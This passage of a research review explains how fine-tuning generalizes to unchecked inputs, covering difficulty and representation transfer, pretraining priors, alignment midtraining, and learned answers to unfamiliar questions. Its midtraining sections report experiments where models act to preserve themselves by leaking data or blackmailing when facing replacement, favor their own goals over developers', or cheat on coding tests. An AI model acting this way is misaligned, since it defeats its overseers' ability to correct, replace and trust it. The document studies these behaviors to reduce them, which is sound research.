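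That weaker assumption can hold even when K changes a lot. In Ren's digit experiment, the size of the kernel's entries changed substantially during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most stayed relatively stable. For a large language model, the kernel is therefore better evidence about which unchecked inputs will see the largest changes in output than about how large those changes will be. The unchecked value of 0.6 in the linear example is not a forecast for a real model, especially after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

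### From easy problems to hard ones

A supervisor may be able to check easy problems but not hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how far training carries in such a case, using six benchmarks of math, science, reasoning and general knowledge. They took the difficulty of each question from the public results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. Their statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, makes the probability of a correct answer depend on the model's ability θ minus the question's difficulty b:

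P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, fine-tuned a model on demonstrations from one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared each one with the same model before fine-tuning.

Training on one level of difficulty helped most on neighboring levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. When the gap was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below the starting model's. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, training on the easiest tenth of questions helped with other easy ones, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upward. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse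 at easy ones.

The size of the effect varied by benchmark. ARC, a set of school science questions, showed almost no change in either direction. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, training at one level helped Qwen models moderately at other levels but mostly did not help Llama models. Each MATH group has only about 132 questions, a tenth of those in the experiment. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between scores are weak evidence. The MMLU-Pro groups are larger, with about 1,200 questions each.

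These results fit a kernel whose entries shrink as the difference in difficulty grows, though Kordi and colleagues measured accuracy, not gradients. A score below the starting model's could come from negative similarity, from learning an answer style that suits only one level, or from more general damage to shared weights. The results also seem to conflict with earlier work by Hase and colleagues. According to Kordi and colleagues, that work found that training on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. It compared fewer and broader levels of difficulty and relied partly on human judgments. Broad levels can overlap in what models find difficult, which would make transfer between them look easier.

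### One procedure in three forms

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, wrote planning problems in three forms that look different but have the same underlying solution. They tested whether training a model on one form improves its performance on the others. In one English problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining them takes 5. The salad and the dressing can be prepared at the same time, so the shortest total is 35 minutes. In the graph form, the model receives a list of which steps lead to which, with each step's duration, and must find the longest path. In the code form, it receives a Python function that finds such a path, along with the function's inputs, and must give the output.

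They trained models on about 1,360 problems in one form and tested them on 225 problems in each form. The models included versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the training methods included GRPO and three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Training on graphs or code usually gave high scores in that form but didn't reliably improve answers to the English problems. Some combinations produced a statistically significant gain, but the scores remained well below those from training on the tested form. Larger models showed the same pattern.

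A small Qwen model trained only on graphs learned to find the longest path in a graph, but it didn't apply that procedure to an English problem about buying headphones. The steps in the problem take 15, 15, 10, 1 and 3 minutes, and the second and third can happen at the same time, so the shortest total is 34 minutes. The model added up all five durations and answered 44.

Lin and colleagues found the same gap in math and physics, and it was uneven. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on either English or code versions of each subject's problems:

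| Subject and tested form | Accuracy after training on the same form | Accuracy after training on the other form |
|---|---|---|
| Math, English | 40.5% | 24.0% |
| Math, code | 58.5% | 48.5% |
| Physics, English | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| Physics, code | 59.5% | 49.0% |

Training on English instead of code reduced performance on code tests by about 10 points, while training on code instead of English reduced performance on English tests by 17 to 20 points. The choice of form therefore matters when a reviewer can check only one.

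Lin and colleagues report that training on easy instances helped with hard ones in the same form, while transfer between forms benefited more from a mixture of data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak transfer that Kordi and colleagues found. A harder planning problem still requires finding the longest path, whereas a harder question on a broad benchmark may require a different skill or fact.

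Graph training had a delayed benefit, however. After 40 steps of GRPO on graphs and 40 on English, the small Qwen model solved 78.2% of the English problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. The graph problems had made the model learn more from English labels, even though they had not visibly improved its English answers beforehand. The benefit depended on the order and form of the training problems. Training on English first and then graphs gave 43.1%. Forty steps on code followed by 40 on English gave 38.2%, worse than the 53.8% from 40 steps on English alone. Training can therefore change a model usefully even when the benefit does not transfer immediately, but somebody has to supply labels in the new form to bring it out, and the Python reviewer cannot do that for Rust.

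### What makes two inputs near each other

Human judgment is an unreliable guide to which unchecked inputs are "near" enough to the checked ones for correction to reach them. A person who knows how to find the longest path would regard the graph and English versions of a planning problem as the same problem, yet training on one often did little for the other. People's sense of difficulty is no better a guide. On MMLU-Pro, Kordi and colleagues found mostly no correlation or a negative one between common human measures of difficulty and the difficulty they inferred from models' results. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with this inferred difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

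Even a careful measure of shared structure can fail to predict how training carries over to other inputs. Lin and colleagues scored the similarity of planning problems by comparing the durations and required order of their steps, ignoring whether the problem was in English or graph form. When a model was trained on English, this score had a correlation of at most 0.15 with its success on graph problems. When it was trained on graphs, the score did not explain its success in English at all. They suggest that learning across forms could be seen as building a kernel that groups similar procedures, which would mean that training partly determines which problems are near each other.

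The one-step formula gives "near" a more exact meaning. An update on x affects the prediction at x′ through K(x′, x), so two inputs are near each other if their raw scores respond to the same changes in the weights. This may agree with human perception, as it did for the handwritten 4 and 9. Because K has an entry for every pair of scores, two inputs can also be near each other for one output and far apart for another. A Python prompt and a Rust prompt, for example, might be near each other for the choice of a variable name and far apart for the next piece of syntax. Nearness also depends on the starting model, since the gradients come from its weights. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu and colleagues found a benefit from showing a model the same programs in several languages before reinforcement learning. This training may have helped by changing which programs were near each other.

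Defining nearness by gradients is not circular, because K can be calculated before training begins, without seeing what improves. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel for 32 examples of a grammar task in 33 seconds, while fine-tuning took 187 seconds, and the difference grew with larger datasets. The calculation uses no labels, so even a reviewer who cannot read Rust could compute how near her Rust prompts are to her Python prompts. The result would help her predict which Rust answers will change most, but not whether they will improve, because that depends on what correct Rust looks like.

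Gradient similarity could also explain why a model might improve only on inputs its reviewer can judge. Take a reviewer who can read Python but not Rust. If Python prompts have similar gradients and most Rust prompts have gradients unlike any of them, training on Python labels will improve the model's Python but do little for its Rust. This could happen even if the model doesn't represent what the reviewer can read. If this explanation is right, then among Rust prompts the reviewer is equally unable to judge, the model's behavior should change more on the ones with gradients more like Python's.

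## What earlier training decides when labels leave several answers open

Even when Python labels change how a model writes Rust, they may fit more than one rule. Suppose every Python program the reviewer picks works and has a comment above each function, while every program she rejects fails and has no comments. A model could match all her choices by learning to write working programs or by learning to write comments. If it learned only to write comments, it might write commented Rust programs that don't compile. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where several rules fit every checked input but disagree on some unchecked ones.

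A model may learn a different rule from the one its trainers intended. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes fine-tuning a language model to tell code from prose, using examples in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted the passages by language instead of content. Both rules fit the training labels, so the preference for language must have come from something else, such as the training method or what the model had learned before.

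### Two senses of the pretrained prior

The two parts of the pretrained prior, existing behavior and readiness to learn, appear separately in the formula for a fully trained linearized model. The starting answer f₀(x′) represents existing behavior, and the kernel K represents readiness to learn. K gives the model an *inductive bias*, a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Two models that start with identical answers to every question could still learn different rules from the same labels if their different weights give them different kernels.

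Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, isolate the inductive bias in a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its output is a weighted sum of input features, and each feature's weight is built from products of numbers in two layers. After pretraining, the researchers reset the network so that it outputs zero on every input, but they keep what the first layer learned. This removes the old behavior, so any remaining influence of pretraining is a preference about what to learn next. They prove that fine-tuning picks, from all the solutions that fit the labels, the one with the lowest value of a certain penalty. In one limiting case the penalty is

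Σ βᵢ² / |bᵢ|

where bᵢ is the weight of feature i after pretraining and βᵢ is its weight after fine-tuning. Relying on a feature costs less if pretraining relied on it too.

Suppose training checks only one input, which has a label of 1 and two features, each with a value of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this label. If pretraining left weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the solution that changes them least is to keep them. The model then outputs 0.9 for an unchecked input with only feature 1, and 0.1 for one with only feature 2. Swapping the pretrained weights would swap these outputs, even though the label and the starting output on the checked input would be the same.

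Pretraining does not have this influence if the network's initial weights are very large. The penalty then becomes an ordinary sum of squares, and each feature gets a weight of 0.5 regardless of what the network learned in pretraining. The theorem covers only this simple kind of network, but Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialization settings also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

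### The RoBERTa experiments of 2020

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of preference in language models. They built 20 sentence-sorting tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface one. In one task, every training sentence in class 1 has a main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while those in class 0 have neither feature. Recognizing the grammatical feature takes some understanding of sentence structure. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has it, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" doesn't, because its main verb is "purr".

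The researchers fine-tuned models on such data and tested them on sentences with only one of the two features. Their *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favors neither. On a balanced test with errors spread evenly across the two labels, a model that follows the grammatical rule 80% of the time scores 0.6.

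A model that cannot recognize a main verb cannot generalize from it, so the researchers first checked what each model could learn by fine-tuning it on unambiguous versions of the tasks. Most models learned both kinds of feature, even after little pretraining, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. The main analysis leaves out cases where a model failed this check.

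Twelve RoBERTa models were pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, then fine-tuned on examples whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. They mostly followed the surface rule, though they could represent the grammatical features. The public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, was the only model tested that followed grammar with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface rule. The models therefore needed much less text to learn to represent grammatical features than to learn to prefer them.

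In further runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. That is 10, 30 or 100 sentences in 10,000. More pretraining reduced the number it took to change the outcome:

| Words of pretraining | Sentences per 10,000 at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
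| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0 |

These averages cover very different tasks. Even without any extra sentences, most models did not sort by sentence length, but they strongly tended to sort by whether a sentence was in title case. The models trained on less text were also often smaller, and RoBERTa-base was trained on additional kinds of text, such as news, so the amount of text alone does not explain the change from 1 billion to 30 billion words.

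### Stories about AI in the training text

More recent experiments apply the same idea to a model's conduct. Researchers train a model on documents about how AI systems behave, or should behave, before it learns to be an assistant. They call this *alignment midtraining* when it happens between pretraining and fine-tuning, where "alignment" means behaving as people intend.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary text for one version and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the remaining two, they made about 1% of the text synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and either behave well or behave badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal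 to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about good behavior | 9% | 6% |
| Extra documents about bad behavior | 51% | 40% |

These figures measure behavior before fine-tuning. All four versions then went through the same supervised and preference training. Afterward, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behavior, so the earlier difference largely remained. The safety examples in this fine-tuning dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, so few labels bore directly on the scenarios, which involved deception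 and power-seeking by the AI.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about bad behavior behaved better than the ordinary model, even though it had behaved worse beforehand. The test was simple, consisting of two-option questions. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the covered set and trained each version only once.

### Two lessons from the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to influence what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that explain the same taste in cheese differently. In one, the model prefers cream cheese to Brie because it values affordable things, and in the other because it values American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different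 spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

The copy with the affordability spec generalized to preferring cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the copy with the America spec took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

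The researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none of them resembling this situation. Combining the documents with fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on demonstrations with written reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, so it accounts for most of the improvement on Qwen3. When the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, fine-tuning alone matched the combination on Qwen3, as both rates approached zero.

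The cheese result could come from either sense of the prior. Documents about affordability might simply make a model favor cheap things, with or without cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separate the two with a calculation on four versions of a model:

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T measures how strongly a version of the model shows the value in question. Suppose the documents raise T from 40 to 60 without the cheese data and from 50 to 70 with it. The result is 70 − 50 − 60 + 40 = 0, so the documents changed the model's existing behavior but not what it learned from the cheese data. A positive result would mean that they also changed what it learned from that data.

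Baines and colleagues reproduced the experiment as closely as the available materials allowed, on six models and both values. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Only Qwen clearly failed on both values. The model with the strongest effect for affordability had no detectable effect for America, and the model with the strongest effect for America had none for affordability. The preference for one lesson over another is real in some models, but it is small and inconsistent at this scale. Baines and colleagues also retested the released email-agent models. The documents reduced harmful actions from 48% to 3% on Qwen2.5, but only from 14% to 11% on Qwen3.

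### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues also built a setting in which ordinary pretraining should matter less. In an invented sea-trading world, an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. It could pick the cheapest crew or follow a Charter that ranks qualified crews mainly by who has had the least work and never mentions cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow one of these rules. They trained a control version on unrelated text. They then trained each version on the task with 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the one the Charter ranked first.

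The table gives results on test cases where the rules disagree. Each cell shows how often the model picked the Charter's crew, then how often it picked the cheapest:

| Documents | Before demonstrations | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favor the cheapest crew | 164 favor the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33% / 14% | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 16% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
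| Profit | 19% / 30% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

Before the demonstrations, the Charter version and the control both picked the Charter's crew a little over twice as often as the cheapest crew. After identical ambiguous demonstrations, they favored opposite rules. This suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations, not just its initial leaning. The comparison is rough because more than half of the control's early answers were in a format the researchers could not score.

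Replacing 164 ambiguous demonstrations, 2% of the total, with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut how often the Charter version chose the Charter's crew from 90% to 13%. Even with a billion tokens of Charter documents, the rate after the same replacement was only 17%. Opposing demonstrations changed the profit version less, lowering its rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The paper's text describes this as a reversal, but the model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's.

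The way gradients work in fine-tuning may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both rules, so a model that follows either rule has little loss on them and gets small gradients from them. The choice of rule affects the loss only on the 164, which are 2% of the data, so they provide all the direct evidence about which rule is right. The same reasoning fits the RoBERTa results, where 100 sentences or fewer were usually enough.

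However, there is no general threshold. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good demonstrations in the email-agent experiment with bad ones. At 2% bad demonstrations, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time if it had been trained on the spec documents and 65% if it hadn't. At 20%, the version with the documents was as bad as the model before this training. Qwen3 did not reach that point until 80%. The documents reduced harmful actions at every proportion of bad demonstrations, but the size of the reduction depended on the model.

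The change appeared only when the models had to assign crews, not when they answered questions about their values. The Charter version trained only on ambiguous demonstrations and the one trained with 164 profit examples were about equally accurate about the Charter's rules, and both answered that they preferred following rules to making money.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of documents without contradicting them. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents that described eight of its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on coding demonstrations that used only four of those rules. Before the demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four rules in 75% of test problems that called for them. After 1,024 demonstrations, it did so in 50%, and the rate for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 48% to 9%.

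### Reinforcement learning after midtraining

Developers now often follow midtraining with long reinforcement learning on math and code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests whether the effect survives this. The researchers started with copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI behavior, trained another on the same number about bad behavior, and left a third without either set. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning. This stage included no safety training, so its rewards gave little direct information about good conduct.

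On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the good-behavior copy did best and the bad-behavior copy did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again for scenarios that the documents did not cover. In most tests of realistic conversation, the good-behavior and bad-behavior copies scored about the same, and at least as high as the copy that had read neither set of documents. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the good-behavior copy did better, and a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the bad-behavior copy did better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

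How closely the documents related to the test therefore mattered more than whether they described good or bad behavior. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made AI conduct more prominent to the model. The result comes from one dataset and one run of each kind, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The experiment also had no ambiguous demonstrations like the cheese conversations, which fit two values equally well. It shows how long an existing tendency lasts through training on other subjects, but not whether the documents would have changed what the model learned from ambiguous demonstrations.

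Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on ambiguous examples from the crew-assignment task. They used a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, and rewarded the choice that both rules supported. Charter documents made a difference of only about 8 percentage points, much less than with supervised fine-tuning, and the models with and without them mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter and then picked the cheapest crew.

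### Does the prior decide?

The cheese and crew experiments show that earlier training can change which rule a model learns when the labels fit more than one. They hold the demonstrations and the training method fixed and vary only the documents, so a difference in the outcome must come from the documents. They don't show that earlier training always decides in such cases, because the training method also matters. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning removed most of the effect without adding any labels that favored either rule.

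Earlier training can also affect which properties of a fine-tuning dataset carry over to new prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that link unsafe behavior to a special token. They then fine-tuned it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every prompt. In some versions of the data, the advice was also in German or in verse. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned on the same prompts without first training on the documents. Models trained on the German or verse versions still picked up those styles to some degree. The method did not work reliably on 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family, and telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful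 advice was better at preventing such advice later.

Most of this evidence also concerns priors that researchers created deliberately, using documents written to favor one reading of a particular ambiguity. Ordinary pretraining text is not written with a later fine-tuning set in mind. The RoBERTa experiments are closer to ordinary pretraining, and in them the preference took billions of words to form and was still unreliable. Some of a model's behavior on unchecked inputs can also come from fine-tuning itself, because the model can learn a fallback answer from the checked inputs.

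For the reviewer who cannot read Rust, these results suggest that a small number of well-chosen Rust labels could help more than thousands of additional Python ones. If a colleague who reads Rust marked a hundred cases in which a plain working program beats a neatly commented broken one, training on those labels would discourage the model from favoring comments. The labels would not help against a rule nobody had thought of. For example, a model that had learned to write programs that pass simple tests, rather than programs that work, might still get all hundred cases right.

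## What a model answers when it does not know

In the cheese and crew experiments, the models could follow either rule, and training decided which one they learned. Other questions have answers the model never learned, such as where an obscure writer was born or how a rare Rust library works. Choosing between rules can't produce the right answer to these, but the model still writes a response. It may have learned that response during fine-tuning, from other questions it couldn't answer.

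### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call a question *unfamiliar* if it requires knowledge the pretrained model lacks. On a familiar training example, the model can lower its loss by using what it already knows. On an unfamiliar one it has little to use, but it can still lower its average loss by learning what kind of answer such examples tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess":

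P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the label or reward function for example i, L is the loss, and P is a single distribution over answers. The formula gives the P with the lowest total loss. It does not include the question, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and repeats it on later unfamiliar questions.

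In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose these are multiple-choice questions whose labels are half B and half C. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has a loss of 1.39 per question. Splitting the probability equally between B and C lowers the loss to 0.69. Memorizing every answer would lower it further, but that takes a separate change for each question, whereas moving probability from A and D to B and C lowers the loss on all of them.

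An earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), found a similar pattern in networks without pretraining. As inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. Unlike the blind guess, which reflects only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning set, this constant reflects the whole training set. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers can instead produce ever more extreme values, though a language model's output probabilities cannot diverge in this way.

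### Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. Their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model, after seeing a few examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. This cutoff is loose, since the correct letter could still be the model's most probable answer on some "unfamiliar" questions.

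They fine-tuned two versions of the model, each on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the first version's training data, the four letters were equally common among the labels. In the second's, the letters were equally common among the labels for familiar questions, but the labels for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both versions favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached an even split among the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

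Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. A model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples gave that response more often instead.

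To check whether the model was only repeating a phrase it had seen often, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed on random examples. The second model's responses did not vary with how familiar the question was. The first model therefore learned when to say "I don't know" from which examples had the label, not from how many did.

The later conference version by Kang and colleagues reports similar TriviaQA results for Mistral 7B, another small model. All of these experiments took their test questions from the same dataset as the training questions, so they don't show whether a default learned on trivia would carry over to a very different task, such as programming.

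### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the most reward on average across the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues added a fifth option to MMLU, E, for abstaining. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among the four letters is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

One version of the reward gave −3 for abstaining, which made guessing the better choice, and models trained with it increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. The other version gave 0, which made abstaining the better choice, and models trained with it increasingly abstained on those questions.

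More generally, an answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average. If abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when p is above 0.6. If abstaining earns −3, answering is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. TriviaQA doesn't list answer options, so a blind guess might be right only 1% of the time. That guess would still earn −2.95 on average, slightly more than abstaining, and the models again guessed when abstaining earned −3.

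Before reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make the models abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This step ensured there were some abstentions to reward. Goldberg (2023) had suggested it in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Many graders give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess among four options then scores 0.25 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines how common such grading is in influential benchmarks. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the reward so that abstaining also earned 1. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Abstaining never earns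 less than answering under this reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model still answered almost half of the questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

### Reward models have defaults too

A reward model may also have to score answers that it lacks the knowledge to judge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half the answers in the familiar training examples were correct. In the unfamiliar examples, one reward model was trained only on correct answers and another only on incorrect answers. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions moved toward 1 and the second's toward 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

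This matters when the reward model then supervises another model. The researchers trained one reward model on graded answers from GPT-3.5, which included true facts that the reward model could not verify. It greatly overestimated the reward for unfamiliar answers. They trained another on graded answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from, and this one did not overestimate the reward. What was unfamiliar to it was also unfamiliar to the model writing the answers, so most of the unfamiliar training examples were wrong and had low rewards.

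Reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based reward model produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% when the reward model was based on Llama's own answers. For summaries of book and film plots, the figures were 54% and 80%. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 47% for biographies and 45% for plots.

### Defaults learned from other hard questions

The blind guess could explain behavior on unchecked inputs without relying on a preference from pretraining. The Llama experiments used the same pretrained model each time, and changing the labels on unfamiliar examples changed the answers to other unfamiliar questions. Similarly, a model could write bad Rust because of the labels on hard Python problems.

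If some of the Python problems are beyond the model and their demonstrations are complete, confident programs, the model may learn to answer any problem it can't solve with a program that looks complete. If the demonstrations had instead been partial programs with the missing part marked, the model might do the same on a Rust problem it couldn't solve, and the reviewer would have changed its Rust output without labeling any Rust. One could test this prediction of the hypothesis by changing only the labels on the hard Python problems.

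Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence from more varied data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to ordinary user requests and tested whether it could recall each factual claim in those answers before training. Three training sets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers were already known to the model. The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

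| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence, when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The three models refused at different rates even though their training sets contained similar numbers of refusals, so that number doesn't explain the difference. The 100% model, whose training answers contained only known claims, was trained to refuse where it lacked knowledge. The 50% model, for which half the claims were unknown, was also trained on many examples of stating facts it didn't know, and it mostly stopped refusing. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because answers in the 100% set also contained more claims on average, 16.5 compared with 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two sets. The 100% model's extra caution also meant fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the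 50% model.

### Wrong answers that feel familiar to the model

A model can get a question wrong without treating it as unfamiliar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, but that is the wrong association for this question. For an obscure person, it may instead name a city with no particular link to them.

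The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions on which its errors had no strong link to the subject, while keeping its correct answers to 1,000 others. The model refused 82% of new questions with errors of this kind, but only 28% of those with errors from strong associations. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly before. When trained on errors from strong associations, the model still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

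The model's internal activity suggests why one default can spread across unlinked errors. In a late layer, the internal states for these errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each other, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and for errors from strong associations. Similar states could make these questions close under the kernel, though Cheang and colleagues did not compute gradients. For Rust, the result suggests that a default learned on hard Python problems would mostly affect problems where the model has little relevant knowledge. It would do less to stop the model from confidently applying a Python habit that is wrong in Rust.

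A default can also depend on the wording of a prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

A habit of guessing also doesn't explain every false answer that appears after fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real places the model already knew fell by 10.3 percentage points from its peak when the invented places had names like "Bergadena", but by 2.1 points when they had random identifiers. Both sets trained the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge, so a general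 habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that facts about similar-sounding places interfere with each other. This interference affects facts the model used to know, while blind guesses are about facts it never knew.

Some questions fall between these cases because a model answers them correctly only some of the time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't describe such questions. To handle them, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each training example according to how well the pretrained model knows the answer, and adds a special "I don't know" token where the model's knowledge is insufficient.

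### Unfamiliar and unchecked inputs

"Unfamiliar" describes what the model knows, and "unchecked" describes what its training signal can distinguish. The two can occur separately:

| | The supervisor can judge the answer | The supervisor cannot judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Training reinforces a good answer | The model can answer well, unless labels train it not to |
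| The model does not know the answer | The label helps form the blind guess | The model may give a blind guess learned elsewhere |

The blind guess hypothesis therefore predicts bad answers on unchecked inputs only if those inputs are also unfamiliar. If the model knows Rust well and the reviewer leaves Rust out of training, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect its Rust code to get worse.

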